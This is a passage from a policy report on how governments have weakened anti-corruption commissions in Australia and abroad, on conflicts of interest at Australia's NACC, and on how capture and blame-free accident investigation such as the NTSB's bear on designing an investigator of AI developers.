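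Explaining the change to parliament, the premier argued that three commissioners would bring a wider range of skills to the commission's decisions and could reduce the tension between a sole commissioner and the inspector (Baird 2016, *Independent Commission Against Corruption Amendment Bill 2016*). After the High Court ruled that the commission had no power to investigate the prosecutor Margaret Cunneen, the inspector accused the commission of "unreasonable, unjust, [and] oppressive maladministration", and he and Latham feuded in public.

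The government took the idea for the panel from an all-party parliamentary committee, which had unanimously recommended it along with 34 other changes. The same bill introduced the rule that a second commissioner must agree to any public inquiry. Baird exempted private examinations from this rule because they do less harm to reputations.

Latham had opposed the idea from the start. SBS reported that she told the committee a panel would compromise the commission's independence and add cost, and that with three full-time commissioners "you'd have a couple of people sitting around twiddling their thumbs".

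The main dispute was about Latham. Labor supported the panel but wanted the law to guarantee her a place on it, while the government said every position should be open to competition. The government introduced the bill on 15 November 2016, and SBS News' *Controversial ICAC reforms voted through* reported that it passed both houses in little more than a day. Latham resigned the following week, more than two years before her term was due to end, and returned to her previous job as a Supreme Court judge.

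The Labor leader, Luke Foley, said the government had removed Megan Latham for investigating donations to the Liberal Party, a case that had sidelined 11 members of parliament. Anthony Whealy, who had worked at the commission, did not think the premier, Mike Baird, was corrupt but expected the public to see the change as payback. Baird replied that the changes would not impede any current investigation, according to SBS News' *Megan Latham quits over ICAC shake-up*.

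The case for having three commissioners was reasonable, but it did not require Latham to reapply. Parliament could have made her chief commissioner for the rest of her term. Its decision not to is the best evidence of retaliation, although the Cunneen affair gave the government another reason to want someone new. Foley's prediction that no commissioner would again dare to investigate the governing party proved wrong four years later, when the commission questioned Gladys Berejiklian in public while she was the Liberal premier.

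### Money: the cabinet sets the budget

A government can also weaken a commission by underfunding it, without changing its law or leadership. In October 2019, Peter Hall, then the chief commissioner in New South Wales, told a parliamentary committee that his agency was underfunded. According to his figures, reported in Greens NSW's *ICAC funding must be independent of the Department of Premier and Cabinet* (2020), cuts of $673,000 had left the commission $3.94 million short of the $28.84 million it needed to keep working at the same pace. The commission had sat for 133 days of public inquiries in 2018–19, up from 47 the year before.

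The revelations about Berejiklian's relationship with Daryl Maguire came out in October 2020, a year after Hall complained. They therefore cannot explain the cuts he described, although Ng writes that the budget cut followed them. The Canberra Times reported that Berejiklian told parliament funding for the commission had risen by 50% under her leadership and that it had received extra grants of $1.72 million and $1.68 million in the previous two years. Her figures do not contradict Hall's, because a budget can grow more slowly than the workload.

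In November 2019 the government asked the state's auditor-general to examine the funding of the commission and three other watchdogs. The resulting report explains how much control ministers had:

1. The commission sent its request to the Treasury, which could ask for changes or decline to pass it on.
2. A committee of cabinet decided the amount. Its discussions were confidential, so the commission did not learn why it had refused a request.
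3. Parliament voted on the budget without seeing what the commission had asked for.
4. The money went formally to the premier, and the government could then hold some of it back as an "efficiency dividend", a saving it expected from every agency.

If the commission ran out of money during the year, it had to ask the premier's department for more. The commission could investigate anyone involved in these funding decisions.

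The Audit Office of New South Wales concluded that the government's role in funding all four watchdogs "presents threats to their independent status". The premier's department considered the risks "more theoretical than real". The auditor-general was describing a weakness in the system and did not establish that anyone had cut a budget in revenge for an investigation. Hall went further and said the government's involvement was unlawful. Government News reported that Bret Walker, a leading barrister, supported him. The auditor-general disagreed and found the overall approach consistent with the law, though she thought the government's right to withhold money was open to dispute.

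After a change of government, the NSW Parliament passed the *Government Sector Finance Amendment (Integrity Agencies) Act 2024*. The treasurer must now tell each integrity agency how much funding it will receive in the budget and explain any difference from its request. A parliamentary committee receives a copy and has three months to report, after which the treasurer has another three months to reply. The government also set aside $20 million for urgent and unexpected work, according to the NSW Government's *Reforms strengthen integrity agency independence*.

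The law makes the funding decision more open but leaves it with the same people. The treasurer has until seven days after introducing the budget to send the explanation, and parliament may well have passed the budget before the committee reports. Greens NSW complained in *Labor Fails to Deliver on Election Promise for Independent ICAC Funding* (2024) that Labor had promised independent funding and delivered only transparency. A rival bill, NSW Parliament's *ICAC and Other Independent Commissions Legislation Amendment (Independent Funding) Bill 2024* (2024), would have let parliamentary committees set the amounts and required the treasurer to explain any departure from them.

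New Zealand offers a practical middle course. Before the government prepares its main budget, a parliamentary committee hears from the heads of several watchdogs, takes advice from the Treasury, and recommends an amount of funding to parliament. Elected politicians still decide, but ministers don't decide alone, and the committee's work comes early enough to affect the budget.

Control over staff can matter as much as control over money. Queensland has a separate integrity commissioner, who advises ministers and officials on ethics. The office answered to parliament, but the government's Public Service Commission controlled its staff and finances. Nikola Stepanov, then commissioner, told Ng that this led to conflict, including over whether the office had enough resources for a growing number of requests. The state fixed the problem in 2024, after she resigned.

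### Mandate: changing what counts as corruption

Before Campbell Newman was elected premier of Queensland in 2012, the state's commission investigated three matters connected with property developers' donations and his time as lord mayor of Brisbane. Labor used the subject in television advertisements that portrayed him as dodgy. The commission found no evidence of misconduct by Newman in any of the three matters. He said that politicians had used the commission as a political weapon for 20 years and that he wanted safeguards.

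Newman had a fair complaint about how an open investigation can affect an election. According to Ng and Gray, he then ordered a review by a former High Court judge and a law professor, who said that most complaints to the commission were trivial, vexatious or misdirected, and that it should concentrate on serious cases.

The resulting 2014 law did much more than protect candidates from damaging publicity. It narrowed the definition of corrupt conduct by requiring every element to be present, where one had been enough before, and by replacing "could" with "would", so that conduct counted only if it would, if proved, be a crime or grounds for dismissal. The commission lost its corruption prevention role and most of its freedom to choose research topics, and the government no longer needed bipartisan support to appoint the commission's head. Tony Fitzgerald, whose inquiry had led to the commission's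 creation, called the changes a "gross abuse of power".

Labor campaigned on reversing the changes and won the 2015 election. It restored the commission's prevention and research work in 2016, and in 2018 widened the definition to cover some conduct by people outside government. The commission recovered most of what it had lost within four years because the next government had promised to reverse the changes.

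**Western Australia.** In 2012, Colin Barnett's Liberal government tried to refocus the state's anti-corruption commission on organised crime, but members of his party objected and the bill lapsed. A second attempt succeeded in 2014, moving responsibility for minor misconduct, prevention and education to the Public Sector Commission, which oversees government employees, so that the anti-corruption commission could focus on serious cases. Barnett said the commission was underperforming and cited reports that three of its investigators had harassed and intimidated people.

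Moving minor cases elsewhere is a sensible response to an overloaded commission. But the law also stopped the commission from investigating misconduct by members of parliament where parliamentary privilege was involved, and neither of Barnett's reasons explains why they needed this exemption. Labor tried to reverse the exemption in 2017, but the opposition did not support the bill.

South Australia had the strongest grounds for reform and made the deepest cuts to its commission. The commission had investigated Doug Barr, a police chief superintendent who took his own life in 2019. Ng and Gray report that, before his death, the commission and the Director of Public Prosecutions had concluded that he would not face prosecution but had not told him. In Operation Bandicoot, the commission issued a press release on the day police arrested six officers over alleged thefts from crime scenes. The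 release did not name the officers, but critics said it was prejudicial. None of the eight officers eventually involved was convicted.

These were serious failures, and parliament could have responded by setting deadlines for telling people they had been cleared and by restricting publicity before a trial. The 2021 law did restrict publicity, but it also removed the commission's power to investigate misconduct and maladministration, took dishonesty offences out of the definition of corruption, and ended the commission's power to open investigations on its own initiative. A separate office now decides which matters the commission can investigate, and the commission cannot publish any report that suggests criminal or civil liability.

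The law passed both houses within 24 hours, and nobody in parliament voted against it. Parliament had not consulted the commissioner, Ann Vanstone, or the ombudsman, who took over the misconduct and maladministration work. Vanstone said the law had "decimated" her jurisdiction, and resigned in 2024 because of the limits on her powers. The speed is hard to justify, because Barr had died two years earlier and parliament had time to ask how the commission's powers related to its mistakes.

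### Checking the former commissioners' estimates

A former commissioner whom Ng does not name told her that Australian commissions last about eight years on average before they get into serious trouble. The commissioner counted major changes to a commission's law after a crisis, judicial inquiries into it, and loss of control over its covert work, and warned staff to be careful as the eighth year approached. Changes to the law are the easiest of these to check:

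| Commission | Created | Major cut or restructuring by law | Years to the first one listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 1989 | 1997, when a new body took over police corruption | 8 |
| Queensland | 1989 | 2001, merger with the Queensland Crime Commission; 2014, narrower definition and loss of prevention work | 12 |
| Western Australia | 2004 | 2014, loss of minor misconduct, prevention and some cases about politicians | 10 |
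| South Australia | 2012 | 2021, loss of most of its remit | 9 |
| Northern Territory | 2018 | 2025, merger with other watchdogs | 7 |
| Tasmania, Victoria, Australian Capital Territory, federal | 2009, 2011, 2018, 2023 | None by 2024 | – |

The five gaps average about nine years. In 1996, before the merger, a new Queensland government set up an inquiry into the state's commission. The Supreme Court stopped the inquiry the following year because of apparent bias. If that inquiry counts as the first crisis, the average drops to just over eight years, almost exactly what the commissioner remembered.

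The evidence for this match is weaker than it looks. The New South Wales change followed a royal commission into the police, which wanted a specialist body, and was not a punishment. The Northern Territory merger followed a review that recommended it as more efficient for a small jurisdiction. The average also leaves out commissions that have had no such cut. By 2024 Victoria's had gone 13 years without one, and parliament had expanded its powers in 2016. The eight-year average is a fair guide to when a cut tends to come, if one comes, but it doesn't show how long a commission can expect to go without one.

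An unnamed former commissioner told Ng that about half of Australia's anti-corruption commissioners had left "in bitter circumstances", nearly always because they had investigated something political. Other interviewees called the job a "poisoned chalice" and worried that good candidates would refuse it.

Early departures are easier to count than bitterness. In the past decade, five heads of commissions have resigned amid controversy: Latham in 2016, Alan MacSporran in Queensland in 2022, Vanstone in 2024, Michael Riches in the Northern Territory in 2025, and Brereton in 2026. But in New South Wales, Latham is the only one of seven former heads to have left because of a dispute with the government, and both of Victoria's former heads served out their terms. A rate of one-half therefore looks too high for the two largest states, at least for early departures.

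The explanation is also too simple. Latham and Vanstone left after parliaments changed their jobs. MacSporran and Brereton left after criticism of their work, and Riches left after allegations about his personal conduct and his treatment of staff. Even if a government welcomed such a scandal, that would not prove the government caused it.

### Five attacks abroad

Australian governments have weakened their commissions without abolishing any of them outright. Elsewhere, opponents have gone further, and the outcomes have varied more.

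In 1977, three years after it opened, Hong Kong's commission was arresting police officers in large numbers, many of them over payments from a drug syndicate in Kowloon. On 28 October, thousands of officers marched to police headquarters to protest against the commission's methods. Some then forced their way into its offices and injured several staff.

The Governor, Sir Murray MacLehose, could not do without his police force, so on 5 November he announced a partial amnesty. The commission would normally take no action over offences committed before 1 January 1977. The amnesty did not cover people who were already facing charges or had fled, and he kept the right to make exceptions for especially serious crimes. Some officers demanded more, but MacLehose refused, and the legislature hurriedly passed a law that made it easier to dismiss officers who disobeyed orders.

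The commission had to drop dozens of cases, and many corrupt officers escaped punishment. But MacLehose left its powers and independence intact, and the government forced more than 100 officers to retire the following year. He had given up past cases to protect the commission's future work, which was unfair to the people who had paid the bribes but probably saved the commission.

South Africa's Directorate of Special Operations, known as the Scorpions, began work in 2001 as part of the national prosecuting authority and combined investigators and prosecutors in the same teams. Its targets included the head of the national police and Jacob Zuma, who became leader of the governing African National Congress in December 2007. The party conference that elected Zuma also resolved to dissolve the unit. Parliament passed the laws to do so in 2008, and a new police unit, the Hawks, replaced the Scorpions.

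The party argued that investigations belonged with the police, and accused the Scorpions of leaking to journalists and staging raids for the cameras. Some of this was fair, as a judicial inquiry led by Sisi Khampepe had criticised the unit's dealings with the media. But the inquiry had also recommended keeping the Scorpions in the prosecuting authority.

Hugh Glenister, a businessman, challenged the change in court. In *Glenister v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2011), the Constitutional Court ruled five to four that the constitution required the state to have an adequately independent anti-corruption unit. The Hawks did not meet this standard because their members lacked secure tenure and a committee of ministers could set policy guidelines for their work. The court gave parliament 18 months to fix the law. It did not object to putting the unit in the police or bring the Scorpions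 back.

*Glenister* gave independence a constitutional basis that no Australian commission has. But the Scorpions had been gone for about two years when the judges ruled, and their staff had scattered. In 2014 the court struck down parts of the amended law too. South Africa did not create another permanent anti-corruption unit in its prosecuting authority until 2024.

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) began work in 2007 under an agreement between Guatemala and the United Nations. Unusually, foreign governments funded it and the UN Secretary-General chose its head, so Guatemalan politicians could not cut its budget or appoint an ally to run it. It investigated alongside local prosecutors, who took the cases to court. In 2015, their investigation of a customs fraud helped bring down the vice-president and then the president, Otto Pérez Molina.

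The agreement's weak point was that it had to be renewed every two years. The next president, Jimmy Morales, supported the commission until its investigations reached his family and his campaign finances. In August 2017 he ordered its head, Iván Velásquez, to leave the country, but the Constitutional Court blocked the order. A year later Morales announced that he would not renew the agreement, and then barred Velásquez from returning from a trip abroad. He accused the commission of violating Guatemala's sovereignty and of selective prosecution. The United States, the commission's most important backer, did little to save it. The court blocked an attempt to close the commission early but could not extend the agreement, and CICIG shut down when it expired in September 2019.

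By 2019, Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission, the KPK, had jailed ministers, governors and a speaker of parliament. In September of that year, parliament took less than two weeks to pass a law that moved the KPK into the executive branch and made its staff civil servants. The law also created a supervisory board whose permission the KPK would need for wiretaps, searches and seizures.

Supporters of the new law said that the KPK needed outside supervision and had no legal way to drop a weak case once it had named a suspect. The second complaint was reasonable, since suspects could wait years without a trial. The new law let the KPK close cases not completed within two years. Students held some of the largest protests Indonesia had seen in two decades, and several people died. President Joko Widodo considered suspending the law by decree but did not.

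In 2021 the Constitutional Court removed the requirement to ask the supervisory board for permission, but left most of the law in place. By then, the change to civil service status meant that staff had to take a test of their national loyalty. The KPK dismissed more than 50 who failed, including Novel Baswedan, one of its best-known investigators. The KPK still brings cases, but the government has much more control over its staff.

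The National Anti-Corruption Bureau of Ukraine (NABU) investigates senior officials, and a specialised prosecutor's office takes its cases to court. On 21 July 2025, the security service and other agencies searched the homes of NABU staff and accused some of them of links to Russia. The next day, parliament passed a law giving the prosecutor general, a political appointee, control over both bodies' cases. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it that evening and said he was removing Russian influence.

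Russian infiltration is a real danger for a Ukrainian agency in wartime, but suspicions about individual employees justify investigating those employees, not giving a political appointee power over every case, as the law did. Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities, in the first large demonstrations against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. European officials warned that Ukraine's financial support and its application to join the European Union depended on independent anti-corruption bodies.

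Two days after signing the law, Zelensky submitted a bill to reverse it. Parliament passed the bill by 331 votes to none on 31 July, nine days after passing the original law. In November, NABU announced an investigation involving a former business partner of the president and about $100 million in kickbacks at the state nuclear power company. Under the original law, the prosecutor general could have taken that case away from NABU.

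### Why some survived

Public support helped but was not enough. Protesters in Indonesia were at least as determined as those in Ukraine, but they lost. The difference was that Zelensky's government depended on European money and could not ignore the people providing it. Widodo had just won a second term, nearly every party in parliament supported the law, and no outside power had similar influence over him.

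The courts generally acted too slowly or could fix only part of the problem. South African judges improved the unit that replaced the Scorpions, Guatemalan judges gave CICIG some more time, and Indonesian judges struck down one bad provision after 20 months. An investigative body can lose its experienced staff, sources and open cases in much less than 20 months.

The bodies that survived with their powers intact were protected by someone their attackers needed. In Hong Kong the protector was the Governor, who did not owe his position to the police, and in Ukraine it was the European Union. In Queensland it was the voters, who removed the government the year after it cut the commission's powers. Ng and Gray argue that the New South Wales commission had been part of public life for so long that any cut to its powers looked like weakness on corruption. It had forced out Nick Greiner, the premier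 who created it, in 1992, and survived even though a court later overturned its finding against him. This pattern comes from a few famous cases, and it would be easy to find a protector after the fact for any body that survived.

How easily a government could attack a commission depended partly on the details of the law. Morales could end CICIG by doing nothing, and in 2025 the US government could empty a board that reviewed cyber incidents because no statute protected it. Zelensky and Widodo needed parliament to act, which at least gave the public a bill to protest against. A law could require bills affecting a commission to wait some weeks, with a public report from the commission on their effects. The New South Wales, South Australian, Indonesian and Ukrainian laws each passed in between a day and two weeks, and a delay would have exposed them to more scrutiny, although it would not stop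 a determined majority.

An investigator of AI developers would have less reason to fear some of this retaliation, because the companies it investigated could not amend its law or set its budget. Ministers might even welcome its findings. The risk of retaliation would arise when a finding embarrassed a government that had bought the developer's systems or courted its investment, or when a company persuaded politicians that investigations were helping foreign competitors. In the United States, a fixed term could offer little protection because of the president's power to remove officials. Such a body would also lack the decades of public familiarity that protect the New South Wales commission, so it would have to win supporters through its early reports before it made powerful enemies.

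## Conflicts of interest, capture and oversight of the investigator

A commission that survives its opponents can still do its job badly. It may go easy on the people it investigates because its staff know them, depend on them or hope to work for them. It may also serve the government that chose its leaders. Both are forms of capture, in which a public body serves someone else's interests instead of the public's. A commission can also overreach by using its powers against people without enough evidence.

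The remedies for these failures can conflict. Investigators who keep their distance from an industry are less likely to favour it, but they also understand it less. An overseer strong enough to restrain a reckless commission might also be able to protect a guilty minister from a careful investigation.

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) spent much of its first three years answering complaints that its head was too close to people who might come before it. The head of Queensland's commission left office over a prosecution that collapsed.

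### The Robodebt referrals

Robodebt used averaged income figures to calculate welfare debts, many of which people did not owe. On 6 July 2023, the royal commission into the scheme referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which had opened five days earlier. Paul Brereton, the NACC commissioner, had already told colleagues that he knew one of the likely subjects well and would take no part in decisions about that person. *For too long it has operated in secrecy*, a newspaper feature (2026), identifies the person as Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the Department of Human Services and a colleague of his in the Army Reserve.

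*Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) uses internal emails and minutes to show that in July Brereton drafted the request for legal advice on whether the alleged conduct could be corrupt. The lawyers replied that his former colleague's conduct would qualify as corrupt if proved, though the law was not free from doubt.

At a meeting in October, Brereton argued that a second inquiry would not appear to add value, because the royal commission had already exposed the conduct and NACC could not punish anyone. He listened to the discussion, then left while Nicole Rose, a deputy commissioner, made the decision. Afterwards he edited the minutes and helped write the reasons for the decision. NACC invited all six people to comment on a draft public statement, and he accepted changes that his former colleague's lawyer had proposed.

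In June 2024 NACC announced that it would not investigate the robodebt referrals. It said Brereton had delegated the decision so that there would be no perception of a conflict of interest. The inspector, Gail Furness, received more than 1,200 complaints, according to Ransley's *Robodebt corruption watchdog to reconsider decision not to investigate referrals*. She asked Alan Robertson, a retired judge, to examine how Brereton had handled the conflict.

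The legal test was whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably suspect that the decision was not impartial, so Robertson did not have to decide whether Brereton was biased. Rose was experienced and nobody had told her what to decide, but she knew the views of Brereton, her superior, and the law required her to follow any directions he gave. Robertson concluded that it was not enough for Brereton to leave the room for the final step.

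In her October 2024 report, Furness found that Brereton had engaged in "officer misconduct". The finding is less serious than it sounds, because the legal definition of the term includes any mistake of law or fact. In its reply, NACC (2024) stressed that she had found no actual bias or intentional wrongdoing, and that Brereton and the referred person had never socialised except at official functions. Brereton accepted responsibility and compared his mistake to the kind that leads appeal courts to overrule judges.

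He had a point about the label, but the comparison with judges is weak. A judge who loses on appeal has usually misread the law in somebody else's case, whereas Brereton misjudged his own conflict of interest, and NACC then gave the public the impression that he had stepped aside.

NACC appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider the decision. In February 2025 he decided that NACC should investigate all six people. Another deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, led the investigation without Brereton. In March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department during the preparation of a cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. NACC cleared the other four, including the former prime minister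 Scott Morrison.

NACC originally declined to investigate partly because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The outcome undermines that reason, since NACC took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and obtained what its report called "key admissions". But nobody faced charges, which supports another of its reasons, that it could not punish anyone. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* quotes the report's explanation that the admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings. Finding out who had misled whom, which took 32 months from the referral, was still worthwhile without a conviction.

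### Brereton's ties to the military

Before joining NACC, Brereton led an inquiry into alleged Australian war crimes in Afghanistan for the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, a military watchdog. He continued to advise that office after he became commissioner. AAP's *Anti-corruption boss faces inquiry over defence ties* reports about 22 consultations since 2023. He also kept honorary posts with army regiments, while defence was a major source of referrals to NACC.

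NACC's *Brief Pack Index* (2026), a set of briefing papers for a parliamentary hearing, sets out his defence that he advised the office informally and without pay, that the attorney-general who appointed him knew he would, and that he took no part in cases that affected the office. But *Commissioner in hot water over defence ties* (Alvaro, 2026) quotes a letter from the next attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, telling him that his declarations did not give details of the "nature and extent" of this work.

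On 31 October 2025 Brereton withdrew from all cases involving defence, but the complaints continued. Furness disclosed that she had received 90 complaints in five months, according to The Nightly's *NACC chief told to choose between war crimes investigations or corruption fight*. She opened an investigation and sent Brereton her draft conclusions on 28 April 2026.

He resigned on 25 May, two years early. In NACC's *Resignation of National Anti-Corruption Commissioner* (2026), he rejected any suggestion of impropriety and said attention to him was distracting from NACC's work. The next day he told senators that, with hindsight, it would have been better not to advise the military watchdog at all. The Nightly's *Outgoing anti-corruption chief Paul Brereton being investigated over ‘personal conduct’ complaint* reported that Furness then revealed she was also investigating a complaint about his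 personal conduct.

In July Furness dropped her investigations. Begley (2026) relays her reasons in a hostile opinion piece, *Systemic corruption at the NACC is a culture, not a legalistic nuance*. She considered the defence matter personal to Brereton, so she thought his resignation had made further work unnecessary. Continuing would also cost public money, and the NACC had also introduced a rule requiring commissioners to tell one another about relevant interests. The NACC welcomed her observation that there were no systemic issues to address.

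Stopping the inquiry saved money, but it left the public without a finding on whether the 22 consultations were improper. It also gives any future commissioner in trouble reason to think that resigning may end an inquiry. Furness had already drafted her conclusions on the defence ties, so finishing that report after hearing his reply would probably have been worth the cost.

Begley accuses NACC of pursuing junior officials while sparing powerful ones. NACC's convictions give this some support. Ten of the 11 it had listed by January 2026 came from cases it inherited, and several involved officials who had looked up restricted records. But computer logs make that offence unusually easy to prove, and NACC has also made corruption findings against senior officials, including the two in the Robodebt case. When Brereton resigned, NACC's 34 open investigations covered current or former members of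 parliament and senior public servants.

Brereton complained that staff were "terrified" of making any mistake because the inspector might call it misconduct. Anthony Whealy, who chairs the Centre for Public Integrity, a research institute, replied that this showed how much the commission's culture needed to change. Parliament could help by creating a separate category for honest legal errors, so that the inspector could correct them without calling them misconduct, a term that also covers bribery.

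### Choosing his successor

Rowland promised a transparent process for choosing the next commissioner. But in August 2026 The Point, a site run by the Australia Institute, reported that the government would not say who was on the selection panel, even to parliament's oversight committee. An official in her department said naming the panel's independent member could expose that person to influence. Geoffrey Watson, a barrister who had worked for the New South Wales commission, told the committee he was "absolutely shocked".

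The names of the selection panel's members became public once the government had chosen a commissioner. Carolino (2026), in *FCFCOA deputy chief justice is planned national anti-corruption commissioner*, reports that the head of the attorney-general's own department chaired the panel, which included a retired federal judge and the head of the competition regulator. On 19 October the government named Robert McClelland, the former Labor attorney-general, as national anti-corruption commissioner for a five-year term from 11 January 2027.

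McClelland left parliament in 2013 and has been a judge since 2015, and the oversight committee approved him unanimously, so it is hard to dismiss him as a government loyalist. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) can investigate the department whose head ran the selection. Western Australia's judge-led panel avoids this conflict of interest.

### The Logan councillors

Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission failed in a different way. In 2017 Sharon Kelsey, chief executive of Logan City Council, reported concerns about the mayor to the commission. The council dismissed her in February 2018. In April 2019 the commission charged the mayor and seven councillors with fraud, alleging that they had dishonestly harmed her by dismissing her.

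The charges automatically suspended the councillors, leaving the council with too few members to function, so the state government dissolved it and appointed an administrator. In April 2021 prosecutors dropped the fraud case for lack of evidence, but the seven councillors had already lost their positions and spent two years under suspicion.

The state's parliamentary committee reported in December 2021 that the commission had not properly weighed the evidence before laying charges, and had failed to act independently and impartially in its dealings with Kelsey's separate employment case. Alan MacSporran, the commission's chair, resigned in January 2022, saying his relationship with the committee had broken down beyond repair.

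Protecting someone who has reported a politician is a good aim, but it may have made the commission less critical of its own case. Police officers seconded to the commission could lay charges without first consulting the Director of Public Prosecutions. A second inquiry, led by Tony Fitzgerald and the retired judge Alan Wilson, recommended that the commission normally get the director's advice before bringing corruption charges. Parliament made this a legal requirement in 2024.

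### What inspectors and committees can do

The federal inspector can investigate corruption inside NACC, handle complaints about it, audit its work and report to parliament, but she cannot overturn its decisions. In the Robodebt case she planned to recommend that NACC reconsider its decision, and NACC agreed to do so before she had finished. NACC also changed its procedures in November 2024, so that senior staff with a conflict must now leave the meeting for the whole discussion as well as the decision.

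Much of an inspector's work is more routine. Parliament of Australia's *Key issues* reports that in NACC's first year, people complained to Furness that they could not contact NACC or get a copy of the web form they had submitted. She did no audit that year, but The New Daily's *Robodebt dominates complaints about anti-corruption body* (2024) reports that she found "systemic issues" in how NACC handled complaints.

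An inspector can usually read confidential files, which a parliamentary committee often cannot. That access let Victoria's inspector reconstruct in 2022 how the state's commission had handled complaints from Emma, the woman whose escape plan police had leaked. But three years later, the law still allowed the commission to refer complaints to police investigators with conflicts of interest.

Committees can question a commissioner in public, press the government to change the law and, in some places, block an appointment. But they generally cannot reconsider a commission's decision in a particular case, and their members belong to parties that the commission may be investigating. There was good reason to trust the committee's criticism in the Logan case because prosecutors had already abandoned the charges.

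### How AI companies could capture an investigator

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire influence over their regulators because they have much to gain, while each member of the public loses only a little and has less reason to organise. James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), described how officials can adopt an industry's outlook without being paid to, because they identify with its people, admire them or move in the same circles. The worry about Brereton's ties to the army was of this kind, though nobody established that those ties changed a decision.

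Researchers have measured some effects of the revolving door, the movement of staff between public bodies and the industries they oversee. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, 2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24% when that senator left office, so clients had been paying partly for the connection.

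The prospect of a job in the private sector does not always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), examined 284 civil cases brought by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. SEC lawyers tended to be more aggressive if they later joined firms that defended companies against the agency, perhaps because tough enforcement showed their skill to future employers. The effect of future jobs seems to depend on whether those employers want expertise or favours.

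AI companies would have reason to hire an investigator's staff, and the investigator would have few places to recruit outside those companies, because most people who know how the largest models work learned it there. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move was improper, and a body that refused to hire anyone from the industry would struggle to understand the evidence.

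Shares create a more direct conflict, because investigators who used to work for a developer may own stock whose value depends on their findings. A private company can also often control when they sell it. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. An investigator bound by such an agreement could hardly write an honest report about the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the terms.

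An investigator may also soften its findings to keep a company cooperative, a pressure that METR acknowledged in its work on the OpenAI incidents. Legal powers to demand evidence would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because engineers can still greatly slow an investigation by answering only the exact question asked.

Most of the available safeguards make it harder to recruit people or to finish cases:

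| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shares, or rights to shares, in AI developers | A financial stake in the findings | Recruits may have to give up a lot of money, and some cannot sell private shares |
| A waiting period before joining a developer | Favours for a future employer | Fewer applicants, unless the public pays them while they wait |
| No work on a former employer's cases for some years | Loyalty to old colleagues | There are few frontier developers, so the team may lose the person who knows most |
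| Complete withdrawal from conflicted cases, including papers and drafts | Influence behind a nominal decision-maker | Leaders lose sight of important cases |
| Analysis of evidence with models from more than one company | Errors or bias in the model of the company under investigation | More computing, and more places where secrets could leak |
| A prosecutor's advice before any charge | Weak cases like Logan | Delay |
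| An inspector with access to every file | Favouritism and overreach | Staff time, and possibly excessive caution |

The ban on owning shares should be absolute, because an investigator can understand a company without owning part of it. A long ban on joining developers after leaving the body is harder to justify. AI knowledge goes out of date quickly, so two years away from the field could set a researcher back much more than a lawyer. The evidence that the prospect of future jobs makes officials lenient is also mixed. A shorter paid waiting period, with a duty to report job offers and withdraw from cases involving the company that made them, would deter fewer good candidates.

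An investigator could also borrow company engineers for a single case instead of hiring them, as crash investigators do with manufacturers' staff. The engineers could explain how a system worked, but they should have no say in what the investigator concludes.

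## Accident investigators that do not assign blame

Crash investigators can work alongside manufacturers because they are not trying to prove anyone guilty. The best-known example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates aviation and other transport accidents. It is also the body people most often propose copying for AI.

### How the NTSB works

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, then made it a separate agency in 1974 because an accident may expose failings in the department. The president nominates its five board members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. These terms do not reliably protect members from removal; in May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term had ended.

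Federal law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, so it does not need to wait for a complaint, and aircraft operators must notify it immediately. For railways, ships, roads and pipelines, the law requires it to investigate only certain accidents, but it can investigate others that are catastrophic or keep recurring, as its chairwoman explains in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

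NTSB investigators can enter the accident site, examine wreckage and records, and subpoena witnesses and documents. If someone ignores a subpoena, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Witnesses normally keep their constitutional right to refuse incriminating answers.

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every engine and cockpit instrument, so under its party system it invites companies, agencies and unions whose products or members were involved in an accident to become parties to the investigation. The parties supply engineers, pilots and other specialists, who examine the evidence in groups led by NTSB staff. Parties cannot send lawyers or insurers, and they cannot release information without permission. They can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on the conclusions.

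The weakness of this system is that victims' families often go on to sue the parties. *Safety in the Skies* (Cynthia Lebow and colleagues, 1999), a study by the research organisation RAND, warned of this conflict of interest and urged the NTSB to use independent experts more. The NTSB can punish a party that breaks the rules, but in practice the punishment is limited. In June 2024 Boeing gave journalists unpublished information about the investigation of a panel, called a door plug, that had come off one of its planes in flight. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the evidence it was gathering but kept the company on as a party, presumably because nobody else knew as much about how Boeing had built the plane.

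A major NTSB investigation ends with a statement of the accident's "probable cause" and a list of recommendations. The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow them, but the transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and explain any refusal.

Nobody can use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Victims can still sue and use much of the factual material investigators collect, but they have to prove fault themselves. The rule gives the parties less reason to fight over the report's conclusions.

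### The Washington collision

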